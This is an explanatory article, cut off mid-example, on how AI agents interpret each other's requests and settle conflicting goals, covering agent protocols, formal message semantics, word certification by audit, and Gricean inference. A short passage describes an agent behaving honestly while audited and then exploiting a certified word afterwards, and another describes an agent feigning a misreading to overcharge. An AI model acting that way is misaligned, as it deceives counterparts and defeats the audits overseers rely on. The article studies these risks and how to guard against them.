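# How cooperating AI agents understand each other's intent and settle conflicting goals

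## What it takes for one agent to understand another

An AI agent is a software system that acts toward a goal with some independence. Most agents today run on a large language model, and their owners increasingly let them interact. For example, one agent may hand part of a job to another, or two agents may negotiate for different customers. These interactions can fail because the agents misunderstand each other, or because they understand each other but have conflicting goals. Methods that fix misunderstandings often do not help with conflicting goals, so it matters which problem the agents have.

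Suppose a buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent for 400 parts "as soon as possible". The message is technically valid. The supplier's agent could put the parts on tonight's plane, at several times the usual freight cost, or on the regular truck, which leaves on Thursday. The buyer has ten days' stock left and would be happy with the truck, but the buyer's agent did not mention the stock. The supplier's agent therefore has to decide whether "as soon as possible" means the fastest delivery at any price or the fastest the ordinary schedule allows.

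### Agents, principals and protocols

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, define an AI agent as a program that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts on them in pursuit of set objectives. In a language-model agent, a model trained on a very large body of text makes the decisions. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes out a next step. Software around the model turns that step into an action, such as a database query or an order, and feeds the result back. Agents of the 1990s exchanged messages in formal languages with hand-built vocabularies, so they could not use a phrase like "as soon as possible" unless someone had defined it. A language model will act on some interpretation of the phrase without being given a definition, which makes agents much more flexible but also allows misunderstandings.

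The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal. The buyer is the principal of one agent and the supplier is the principal of the other, and each agent is the other's counterpart. An agent owes its counterpart much less than it owes its principal. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Nor does Claude have to follow instructions from agents that are not its principals. So "as soon as possible" reaches the supplier's agent as a customer's request, and it can weigh the request against what the supplier wants. (To speak of what an agent wants is shorthand. It means the outcomes toward which the agent steers, usually because its principal set them as the goal.)

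Developers rely on agent communication protocols, which are published standards for the format and order of messages between agents. Two that come up often are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects one agent to another. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents MCP as a single replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to need. With MCP, the supplier's agent can look up how many parts are in the warehouse. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also houses MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By the foundation's own count, in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and companies already use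 it in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones.

In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reduces the A2A standard to four objects: a card on which an agent publishes what it can do and how to reach it, a task with a status, the messages, and the artifact the task produces. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. A buyer's agent, for example, can see the supplier agent's card and the status of its order, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

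The A2A project's documentation has an example similar to the one above, in which a mechanic agent at a car repair shop asks a parts supplier's agent, "Do you have part #12345 in stock for a Toyota Camry 2018?" The question leaves little room for misreading because both agents can look up the part number and the answer is yes or no. The same protocol would deliver a vaguer phrase like "as soon as possible" just as reliably, so successful delivery doesn't show that the receiving agent understood the message.

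### Four steps from message to outcome

Four things have to happen for the 400 parts to arrive as the buyer wants. The message has to reach the supplier's agent, and that agent has to parse it, which means picking out the item, quantity and delivery terms. Both agents have to give the message the same meaning. They also both have to want the outcome it describes, or at least be willing to bring it about.

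Two agents are syntactically compatible if they can send, receive and parse each other's messages. Semantic alignment also requires both agents to take a message to call for the same outcomes. If the buyer's agent means delivery by truck and the supplier's agent books a plane, the two are syntactically compatible but semantically misaligned, and no error message will appear.

Yuan and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, dividing a protocol's work into communication, syntactic and semantic layers. They conclude from a survey of 18 protocols that the semantic layer gets the least support. In their example, a human travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts, but a protocol can deliver and parse the instruction without detecting the ambiguity. Their scheme covers meaning but not willingness,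 which needs a separate step because the supplier's agent can know exactly which delivery the buyer wants and still refuse to provide it at the buyer's price.

A message can be unclear because its terms are ambiguous or because it omits details, a distinction Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) make in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. The word "switch", for example, has several senses. A request for a ticket to New York may contain no ambiguous words but still omit the airport, the date and the class of service. The buyer's message has both problems because "possible" is ambiguous and the message omits the latest acceptable date and the most the buyer would pay for freight.

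An agent that receives an ambiguous request may guess, reject it as too vague, or ask the sender to clarify which meaning they intended. To allow for such questions, an A2A task can pause and signal that it needs more input, and the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a tool request a missing detail during a call. The agent must still notice that it needs to ask.

### What the sender would accept

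To understand the message, the supplier's agent tries to recover the buyer's intent, which is the range of outcomes the buyer would accept as fulfilling its request, given all its limits, including those it did not state. Here, that range includes any delivery of 400 sound parts within ten days at close to the normal freight rate. It excludes the plane, along with many outcomes nobody would think to mention, such as 400 parts left at the wrong factory.

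In its guidance to Claude, Anthropic similarly distinguishes a principal's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and from background standards that the principal might not mention even if asked. A programmer who wants a bug fixed probably does not want the program rewritten in another language. Claude should also read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. The guidance concerns principals, but an agent needs the same skill to read a counterpart's request. If a buyer asks for delivery "as soon as possible", a supplier's agent would be reading too literally if it put the goods on tonight's plane, and too liberally if it concluded that the buyer needed a standing monthly order and set one up.

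A completed task is weak evidence that two agents understood each other, because several outcomes can satisfy an intent and an agent can produce one of them by luck. Suppose the supplier's agent ignores delivery terms and sends everything by truck. If that happens to suit the buyer, neither side learns that the agent ignored the terms. The agent then sends the next order by truck too, even though the buyer has only one day's stock left and needs faster delivery.

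The buyer's agent also has to interpret what it is told. A production manager may have said "we're getting a bit low on these", which the agent turned into "as soon as possible". The supplier's agent could then read the message exactly as the buyer's agent meant it and still send something the manager would never have approved.

### Speech acts and common ground

Designers of agent protocols have borrowed two ideas from the study of human conversation. One is the speech act, which is something a speaker does by saying something. For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I'll have them there by Tuesday." Fleming and colleagues credit the idea to the philosopher John Searle, and describe an older agent language whose messages carried labels for acts such as REQUEST, INFORM and PROPOSE.

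Such a label identifies the kind of act a message performs, but not its content. The buyer's message is plainly a request, but knowing that does not help anyone choose between truck and plane. Mistaking the kind of act can still cause problems. If the supplier's agent answers, "Thursday is possible," it may be describing the truck schedule, or it may be making a commitment, a promise about its own actions that the other side may rely on. If the buyer's agent mistakes a remark about the schedule for a commitment and cancels its backup order with another firm, the buyer could run out of parts even though both agents agree on what "Thursday" means.

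Common ground is what both parties know, and know that they both know. Yuan and colleagues take the notion from Herbert Clark, who studied conversation as a joint activity. The second condition matters when an agent decides what to leave out of a message. Suppose the supplier's agent has learned from an earlier order that the buyer normally keeps ten days' stock. If the buyer's agent does not know that the supplier's agent has learned this, it cannot safely omit the stock level. The supplier's agent, in turn, cannot tell whether a bare "as soon as possible" takes the ten days for granted or means that the stock has run out early. Once each knows that the other knows, the short message is enough.

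Two clerks who have done business for years can be brief with each other because they share plenty of common ground. Two agents from different companies may have only just found each other through a published card, and neither can check the other's memory to see what it knows.

### Misunderstanding and conflict

Agents can have a shared goal or mutual understanding without the other. The parts order illustrates each combination if we suppose that the buyer sometimes gets parts from its own warehouse instead of the outside supplier.

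| | The agents share a goal | Their goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand each other** | The agent at the buyer's own warehouse knows about the ten days' stock and sends the parts by truck. | The supplier's agent knows the truck would do, and adds a rush fee anyway. The buyer's agent refuses to pay it. |
| **They misunderstand each other** | The warehouse agent books a plane, and the company pays for speed it did not need. | The supplier's agent quotes for air freight. The buyer's agent takes the quote for profiteering and walks away, though both sides would have agreed on the truck. |

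*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the failures in the two columns "miscoordination" and "conflict". Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents have the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically. Two agents that both want a prize only one of them can win therefore have different goals. So do a buyer and a supplier, who both want the sale to go through but want the price to move in opposite directions. Most real dealings involve a similar mix of shared and opposing interests.

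Miscoordination can look orderly while it is happening. VentureBeat describes a patient who needs a specialist. One agent assesses the symptoms and passes on a diagnosis code, and other agents find an appointment, verify the insurance and check the drugs. Every agent finishes its own task and none works against the patient, but the pharmacy agent may still recommend a drug that clashes with the patient's history, because the symptom agent knew the history and did not pass it along. The article reports on a division of Cisco that is promoting its own remedy, so it is not a neutral source on how often this happens, but the example is clear.

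*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as a technical fault that communication standards, shared conventions and better error handling can reduce. It attributes conflict to the agents' incentives. For example, even a perfectly clear message from the buyer does not remove the supplier's reason to charge a rush fee.

A misunderstanding can be hard to tell apart from a real conflict from the outside. In the quarrel over air freight, a log of the exchange would show a high quote, an angry reply and a broken-off negotiation, just as it would in a real dispute over money. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a business instructs Claude to respond only in formal English and a user then writes in French. The business and the user seem to be at odds, but the business may have cared only about tone and never thought of French speakers, in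 which case there is no conflict to resolve. Anthropic tells Claude to work out what the business most plausibly wanted, and has separate rules for genuine conflicts.

One way to tell a misunderstanding from a conflict of goals is to have both sides state everything they would accept. If the dispute disappears, it was a misunderstanding. But a side may have good reason to withhold private information, meaning facts, such as a price limit, that it knows and the other side does not. The supplier's agent might even pretend to have misread the request, using "you did say as soon as possible" as an excuse to sell expensive freight. Discovering that one side lacked some fact does not settle the question either, because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, uneven information can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with competing ones.

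Two agents can appear to agree while meaning different things. Suppose the buyer has one day of stock left. The supplier's agent replies, "Confirmed: 400 parts, as soon as possible," and the buyer's agent records the order as settled. The buyer's agent expects the parts to leave by plane tonight, but the supplier's agent has reserved space on Thursday's truck. An open disagreement would have prompted one of them to check, but because both agents used the same words, neither has a reason to ask a question, and the mistake stays hidden until the buyer runs out of parts.

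### Six views and three disputed questions

Researchers and developers hold six main views on how to close these gaps. The first is to fix meaning in the protocol, so that the delivery field accepts a date and a cost limit but not "as soon as possible". The second is to leave the wording loose and rely on the receiving agent to infer the sender's intent from context. The third is clarification, in which the supplier's agent asks which delivery the buyer meant and confirms the answer before acting. The fourth is to look for bargaining rules that lead self-interested agents to good deals when their goals conflict. The fifth is to let the agents negotiate freely in ordinary language, working out meaning and terms together much as people do. The sixth is to put one agent in charge of assigning the work and settling disputes.

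These views differ on three questions. Do teams of agents fail mainly because they misunderstand one another, or because their goals conflict? Will more capable models only coordinate better, or will they also get better at pursuing conflicting goals? And should a negotiating agent serve only its own principal, or also give some weight to its counterpart and to people outside the deal?

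## Fixing meaning in the protocol

When each agent interprets a message privately, nobody can check beforehand that two agents interpret it the same way. The buyer doesn't learn that the supplier's agent took "as soon as possible" to mean air freight until the bill arrives. People who want to fix meaning in the protocol therefore want the standard to define what a message requires, just as it already defines where the sender's name goes. An outsider with the standard and a log of the exchange could then tell which agent had departed from the standard.

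Part numbers already work this way, and the hope is to do the same for delivery terms, promises and other things agents regularly need to tell each other. Fleming and colleagues also argue that agreed definitions are more efficient. An agent can ask about an unclear request, but every question and every answer takes a full run of a language model, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds the two agents will need. Once both agents have accepted a definition, applying it takes very little computation.

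### One message in KQML and FIPA-ACL

Researchers designed languages for agents long before language models existed. The first to be used beyond a single project was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of an American military research programme on sharing knowledge between programs. Its best-known successor is FIPA-ACL, an agent communication language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002), which became a standard in December 2002, sets out the language's message types.

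In FIPA's format, the supplier's agent could report the truck schedule like this:

```
(inform
  :sender    supplier-agent
  :receiver  buyer-agent
  :content   "((= (departure-day next-truck) thursday))"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  parts-delivery)
```

The first word names the speech act. The language field gives the formal grammar of the content, and the ontology field gives its vocabulary. An ontology here is a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. The parts-delivery ontology might define "departure-day" as the day a vehicle leaves the supplier's depot, so the buyer's agent could not mistake Thursday for the day of arrival.

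A KQML version would look almost the same, with "tell" in place of "inform". KQML's designers pictured each agent as having a store of facts, so that telling reported an entry in the store and asking requested one. They gave these acts no strict logical definition at first, and different projects developed dialects that the others' agents could not understand. FIPA tried to avoid this problem by defining every act in logic.

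The FIPA library contains 22 acts, among them proposing, agreeing, refusing and cancelling. An agent has to support only one of them, "not-understood", which it sends to report that it could not interpret a message and why. In FIPA's example, an agent sends it in response to a question that names an unfamiliar ontology. The sender of the question at least learns that its message had no effect, though FIPA concedes that it may not understand the explanation either.

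### What "inform" requires of the sender

FIPA allows agent i to inform agent j of a fact φ only when this condition holds:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. The symbols ∧, ¬ and ∨ stand for "and", "not" and "or". So the supplier's agent may send the message about the truck if it believes that the truck leaves on Thursday and does not believe that the buyer's agent already has a view on whether it does. It does not have to find out what the buyer's agent knows first.

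FIPA also specifies the sender's intended effect, that the buyer's agent comes to believe the fact (Bⱼφ). The standard does not guarantee this effect, because the buyer's agent may not trust the supplier's agent.

The first half of the condition requires sincerity. The FIPA standard notes in a footnote that an agent may sometimes prefer to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it treats such cases as out of scope. This excludes much of bargaining, since a supplier's agent can refuse to reveal its lowest price but breaks the rules if it bluffs about it.

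The second half rules out some useful messages. At the end of a deal, the buyer's agent might want to read the terms back ("So that's Thursday, by truck") to catch any mistakes. It believes the supplier's agent already knows the terms, so it cannot use "inform". It cannot use FIPA's separate "confirm" act either, because that requires the sender to believe the receiver is uncertain.

### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

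A deeper objection is that no outsider can tell whether a sender has met the condition. Suppose the truck leaves on Friday. The supplier's agent may have lied or believed an outdated schedule, and the message would look the same either way. Inspecting the agent's program doesn't settle which, because one program may keep a list labelled "beliefs" while another does the same work without one, and two programs with identical lists may act on them differently. Language models make this harder, since the same model may give different answers about the truck depending on how someone phrases the question.

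The main argument for putting meaning into the standard was that outsiders could check it. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that the beliefs and intentions of agents built in different ways "cannot be uniformly determined". He proposed a social semantics, which defines a message by the commitments it creates between the agents.

A promise shows the difference most clearly. FIPA defines "agree" as informing the other agent that one intends to do something. If the supplier's agent agrees to deliver on Thursday and then drops the intention, no one can observe a violation, because the report may have been true when the agent sent it. Under a social semantics, the same message creates a commitment to deliver on Thursday. If the agent doesn't deliver, it has violated that commitment, whatever it privately intended.

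Commitments can also be conditional. A quote for the 400 parts might commit the supplier to a price if the buyer accepts within 24 hours. Singh developed the scheme in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about what is true at different times, which suits such deadlines. If the buyer's agent accepts after 20 hours and the supplier's agent then asks for more money, both messages are in the log and anyone who reads it can see the violation. Some payment systems for agents take a related approach and use signed mandates to record what a user has authorised.

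I think this is a better foundation than FIPA's for dealings between companies, but it still needs a definition of what each party is committing to.

"Delivery on Thursday" could mean that the supplier must send the parts on Thursday or that the parts must reach the buyer's factory by then. Checking whether an agent kept its promise therefore requires a shared vocabulary as well as a log. Making a commitment public also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep it, and coding agents working in teams do break promises to one another.

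### The cost of a shared vocabulary

In one of FIPA's examples, an agent invites offers to sell 50 boxes of plums, asks for a price below 10, and names "fruit-market" as the ontology. The message does not specify the size of a box, the currency, or whether the price is per box or for all 50. Somebody has to define these details in the fruit-market ontology, and every buyer and seller has to adopt the same version.

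FIPA offered no procedure for reconciling the ontologies of two agents when they differed. Fleming and colleagues point out that the ontology field was only a label, and they also blame the heavyweight formal languages in which developers had to write the content. Yuan and colleagues similarly attribute the limited use of these languages to hand-built vocabularies that were too rigid for open-ended work. Later attempts to describe web services formally relied on ontologies that took a lot of work to maintain, and they fitted poorly with the ordinary interfaces developers already used.

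Telecommunications companies still have this problem. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how network operators rely on shared data models and pay repeatedly to connect them, because no standard can cover in advance every vendor's extension or every new measuring instrument. For example, one established model of optical networks represents a network as a single structure with several layers, while another represents each layer as a separate network, with references between the networks. Each also has concepts with no equivalent in the other. Experts wrote both models, and both describe the same equipment, so better-informed designers would not have prevented the mismatch.

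Janz and colleagues suggest that two agents could reconcile their vocabularies themselves by comparing them in ordinary language, using examples, documents and, where necessary, questions to a human expert. If the agents use different names for the same thing, a dictionary entry is enough. If one agent draws finer distinctions, it passes on those that the exchange needs. If one agent lacks a concept, it adds the concept to its own ontology and records the change, or asks a human for help if no description is adequate. The agents then generate a translator, ordinary code that handles later messages without a language model.

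This would directly reduce the cost of ontologies, most of which is skilled labour. However, the proposal is still a sketch, with illustrations but no trials, and the draft expires on 12 December 2026. It also relies on the agents understanding each other during the one conversation on which the translator is based. If they wrongly match "dispatch date" with "delivery date", the translator will repeat the error in every order until somebody notices.

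### What current protocols leave out

Today's protocols mostly avoid the burden of ontologies by leaving meaning to the agents. In their April 2026 survey, Yuan and colleagues scored 18 protocols on nine features, three for each of the survey's three layers. The scores of the two best-known protocols follow the general pattern at the lower layers but differ markedly at the top.

| Layer | Features scored | Support in MCP | Support in A2A |
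|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport, streaming, security | Explicit for the first two, partial for security | Explicit for all three |
| Syntactic | Message schema, task lifecycle, error handling | Explicit for schema and errors, partial for lifecycle | Explicit for all three |
| Semantic | Clarification, shared context, verification | Little or none | Explicit for the first two, partial for verification |

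Verification here means a way to check that a plan or result matches the intended outcome. Thirteen of the 18 protocols explicitly define a transport, but at least ten have little or no support for clarification. Two smaller protocols, Agora and PXP, explicitly support all three semantic features.

Yuan and colleagues worked from published specifications, so the scores reflect what each protocol specifies, not how well agents perform. A2A scores well on clarification because a task can pause for a question, but the score doesn't measure whether agents notice when they need to ask one. MCP's poor score is slightly out of date because the July 2026 release added support for such questions.

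Where the protocol has no mechanism for fixing meaning, developers define terms elsewhere, such as in a prompt or in the code around the model. The supplier's developer might tell its agent, "Treat 'as soon as possible' as the next scheduled truck." That works until the buyer's developer writes, "Say 'as soon as possible' when we need something within 24 hours." Neither company can see the other's prompt. Yuan and colleagues call such workarounds technical debt, shortcuts that save effort now but make the system harder to maintain later.

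### Adding a semantic layer

Several groups now want to put meaning back into the protocol without repeating FIPA's mistakes. Fleming and colleagues at Cisco propose adding two layers on top of the existing internet stack. Layer 8 covers the form of a conversation, with standard message envelopes and a list of speech acts much like FIPA's. Layer 9 covers meaning and adds the step that FIPA lacked.

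Before two agents using Layer 9 start work, they find out which formal descriptions of the task each supports, negotiate which one to use, and lock that choice, using messages named SL-HELLO, SL-SELECT and SL-LOCK. The locked description, called the Shared Context, defines the concepts, tasks and parameters of the exchange. Software then checks every message against it before passing the content to or from the language model.

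For the parts order, the Shared Context might require a part number, a quantity, a latest arrival date and a maximum freight charge. The buyer's agent could no longer send "as soon as possible", because the phrase is not a date. It would have to check the stock level, see that ten days' supply remains, and enter a date the truck can easily meet, so the supplier's agent would not have to guess at the buyer's requirements.

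Fleming and colleagues compare the present with the early web, when HTTP, the protocol for fetching web pages, began simply and gradually took on logins, caching and much else. They want to standardise meaning before every company embeds its own version in general-purpose messages. Their architecture is a research proposal, not an adopted standard, and they say no current agent protocol does what Layer 9 would do.

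A draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, specifies message content in more detail. *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires six fields in the semantic part of any message about a task. The right-hand column below applies them to the parts order, using an invented vocabulary.

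| Field | Purpose | In the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| `@context` | Expands short names into unique identifiers | `parts:` stands for the full address of a parts-trade vocabulary |
| `@type` | Marks the block as a semantic profile | The same in every message |
| `ontologyId` | Identifies the vocabulary | The parts-trade vocabulary |
| `ontologyVersion` | Identifies its version | 1.0 |
| `capabilityRefs` | Lists what the receiver must be able to do | `parts:ShipFromStock` |
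| `intentRef` | Identifies the goal | `parts:ReplenishByDate` |

A sender can also tie a word to one of its senses. In the draft's example, a request for a technical translation ties "LLM" to "large language model" so that the translator does not mistake it for the law degree. Ordinary language may accompany the identifiers but cannot replace them. The buyer's agent could still add the comment "as soon as possible", but the supplier's agent could not base a decision on its guess at what that meant.

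The receiving agent then checks whether the two sides' terms fit together. The result is "Compatible" if every required condition holds and "Incompatible" if a completed check finds a conflict, for example over units of measurement. If the agent cannot complete the check, perhaps because it cannot obtain the right version of a vocabulary, the result is "Indeterminate". In the last two cases, it must not proceed as if the agents had agreed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two cases because failing to find a shared meaning does not prove that there isn't one.

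The draft has become stricter over the past year. In the April version, under the same title, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose between rival translations of a term partly by a confidence score. The October version no longer allows this. Even a similarity score of 0.99 leaves the result Indeterminate unless the receiver has accepted a validated mapping between the two vocabularies, because terms with similar descriptions may still differ in their units or limits on use. The change fits the draft's aim of removing guesses about meaning, since a confidence score is such a guess.

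The latest version is dated 19 October 2026 and expires on 22 April 2027. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Its examples illustrate how processing should work and are not test results. It also contains no complete vocabulary for any industry, so somebody would still have to write the one for parts. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has taken on the related task of developing a formal ontology that would make communication between agents verifiable and consistent.

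Both layered designs make the sender decide what it means, which helps when the sender knows but can do harm when it doesn't. In the earlier example, the production manager said, "We're getting a bit low on these." If the form requires a latest arrival date, the buyer's agent may make one up. The supplier's agent then has no reason to question the precise date, whereas a vague phrase might at least have prompted it to ask.

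### Certifying words by testing

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) test whether two agents already use a word in the same way, rather than defining it for them. The agents then rely only on words that pass. The approach draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described the "stimulus meaning" of an expression as the situations that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it. The agents can work in completely different ways internally, so long as they respond alike.

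Suppose the buyer and supplier want to test the word "urgent". They first need a set of events that both agents can see, each with a fixed identifier, such as records of past orders that show the stock level and requested date. For every record, each agent gives a verdict of assent, dissent or neutral on whether "urgent" applies. A public ledger stores the verdicts, and nobody can alter it undetected, so an outsider can later repeat the calculation.

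The test then counts contradictions, where one agent assents and the other dissents. It compares only records on which both agents gave a definite verdict. The test also sets a minimum for coverage, so that a word can't pass because of a few convenient cases. Coverage is the share of records on which both agents gave a definite verdict, out of those on which at least one did.

Say that the agents have 60 such records. Both take a side on 52, and one of them is neutral on the other eight, so the coverage is 87%. If the agents never contradict each other on the 52, their observed contradiction rate is zero. The true rate could still be higher, because a small sample can easily miss a rare disagreement. Schoenegger and colleagues allow for this with the Wilson upper bound, an estimate of how high the true rate might plausibly be:

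u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here k is the number of comparisons, p is the share of them that are contradictions, and z depends on the confidence level (about 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound). A word passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold, 5% in this example.

With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²). At 52 comparisons this gives 4.9%, so "urgent" passes, but at 51 it gives just over 5% and the word fails. A single contradiction raises the number of comparisons needed to 87, and a second raises it to 118, so certifying a word soon takes many more comparisons unless the agents almost never differ on it.

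Schoenegger and colleagues present the result as a guarantee, at the chosen confidence level, that the true contradiction rate is below the threshold, but the Wilson bound is an approximation. Two agents that contradict each other 5% of the time would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time, rather than the 5% the guarantee implies. An exact calculation would require 59 clean comparisons. The difference is small, but it would matter to someone certifying hundreds of words for a hospital.

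Words that pass form the certified core, and the agents use only these for decisions they need to agree on. They may use other words for exploration and low-stakes talk. Because an update to either model can change how it uses a word, the testers recertify the core from time to time by repeating the audit with fresh events and removing any word that no longer passes.

Renegotiation can restore a word that has dropped out of the core. The agent that has given more definite verdicts on the word counts as more entrenched, and its usage becomes the reference. If the other agent adopts that usage and the pair passes a new audit, the word returns to the core. Schoenegger and colleagues call this a sketch, and one weakness is that it can favor one business over another. A supplier's agent that has judged thousands of orders would usually be more entrenched than a customer's, so its reading of "urgent"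 would prevail, even if the supplier charges extra for urgent orders.

### How much vocabulary survives

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents with six colour words. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for the audit and 600 for checking the result. The threshold was 5%, and the verdicts included a little random noise. In one condition, the two agents followed identical rules. In another, one agent had drifted on some words, and in the last, the agents followed different rules chosen at random.

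| How the agents' rules compared | Average words certified, of 6 | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, apart from noise | 3.8 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One agent had drifted on some words | 2.6 | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Different rules chosen at random | 0.2 | 40.7% | 1.8% |

Certification kept disagreement near 2% throughout, but did so by shrinking the vocabulary. When the agents diverged widely, no word passed in 95 of 100 runs, so the 1.8% disagreement rate can only come from the other five. An empty core is still a useful warning that two agents should not work together unsupervised. The first row is more troubling for everyday use, because on average more than two of the six words failed even though the agents followed identical rules. Noise and limited samples made it impossible to show that they agreed.

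A second simulation tested recertification by changing how one agent used a word partway through. When the certified core was left as it was, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With recertification, disagreement fell back to about 2%, but the core shrank from 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation then brought the core up to 4.0 words.

In a small test on real language models, Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, each on 150 content moderation examples with a different mix of labels. Of the six words "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate", only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, at a slightly looser threshold of 6%. Restricting the models to those two words cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%.

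That result is encouraging as a demonstration, but the check used only 50 events, so the lower figure probably reflects a couple of contradictions. Which words survive matters more. A moderation system that cannot rely on "harmful" or "escalate" has lost the words it most needs, and people tend to argue about important words because a lot depends on what they cover. The method can show that two agents disagree about "harmful", but somebody still has to decide what the word should mean.

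Certifying single words also doesn't guarantee that agents will agree on phrases made from them. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". "As soon as possible" has the same problem, since nobody could work out its meaning in a freight order from "soon" and "possible". A tester could put the whole phrase through the audit, but there is no limit to the number of phrases agents might want to use.

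### When agents have a reason to mislead

The method assumes that the agents answer the audit honestly. If a supplier charges a fee for urgent orders, its agent could apply "urgent" as narrowly as the buyer's agent does during the audit, so that the word passes, and then apply it to almost everything once real orders arrive. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought such a scheme was probably beyond current systems, because an agent would have to recognise the audit, pretend consistently and switch later. But the agent wouldn't have to devise the plan itself, since the supplier could write it into the agent's instructions.

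Schoenegger and colleagues suggest unannounced audits and hidden test cases as safeguards for more capable agents. Another option would be to treat the verdicts as commitments, in Singh's sense. If the supplier's agent said in the audit that an order with ten days' stock was not urgent, the supplier would owe a refund for any rush fee on a similar order. The buyer would no longer need to know whether the agent had been sincere, because a public ledger would show what it had said. The two sides could still argue over which orders were similar enough.

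Two agents can honestly agree on what a term means and both be wrong. If they run on the same underlying model, they may share an odd reading of "urgent" and pass the audit easily, while the production manager and the supplier's warehouse both mean something else. The audit compares the agents with each other, so catching this error would require adding their principals' verdicts to the ledger.

Agreeing on what words mean also does not change the agents' goals. The supplier's agent may accept that the order is not urgent, state correctly that the truck leaves on Thursday, and raise the price by 10% because it suspects that the buyer has no other supplier. The buyer's agent will understand every term of that offer. A structured offer with fixed fields for price and date would make their differences easier to see, but the agents would still have to bargain over them.

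## Inferring what the other agent wants

A protocol can require a delivery date and a freight limit, but no standard can list every limit that a sender takes for granted. The buyer also expects the parts to arrive when somebody is at the factory to unload them, and expects the supplier not to take them from another order the buyer has already placed. People work out what someone else wants from that person's words and actions and from the situation. Supporters of inference want agents to do the same.

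People leave a lot unsaid in everyday requests. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space, but expects it to spare current projects and any file without a backup. Another user asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and expects it to remove the internal comments about pricing first. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built 205 such tasks in simulated settings where an agent could discover the unstated requirements by exploring. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. These tasks were harder than ordinary requests because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model had failed.

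### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer what a speaker means from the speaker's words. People in a conversation normally assume they are cooperating, so each expects the other's remarks to serve the purpose of the conversation at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four maxims: be truthful (quality), give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). He meant the maxims as a description of how people normally talk, not as advice.

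A listener can use the maxims to infer more than the speaker says. Suppose the buyer's agent asks for quick delivery and the supplier's agent answers, "There's a truck on Thursday." The buyer's agent can conclude that the truck has room for 400 parts, since the answer would be irrelevant if it were full. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The supplier's agent could still add "but it's full" without contradicting itself, so an implicature is weaker than a statement, and much weaker than a commitment.

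### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. It has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, define as follows:

```
Literal listener:    L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) · [[u]](s)
Speaker:             S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))
Pragmatic listener:  L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u | s)
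```

Here s is what the speaker might mean and u is what the speaker says. P(s) is the prior, or how likely the listener thought s was beforehand. u(s) is 1 if the words are true of s and 0 if they are not, C(u) is the effort of saying them, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful words. ∝ means "proportional to". The literal listener only rules out meanings that would make the words false. The speaker picks words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, and the pragmatic listener infers the meaning from that choice.

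In the standard example, a speaker must use one word to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". The values in the table are for α = 1, words that all take equal effort, and a listener who initially considers each object equally likely.

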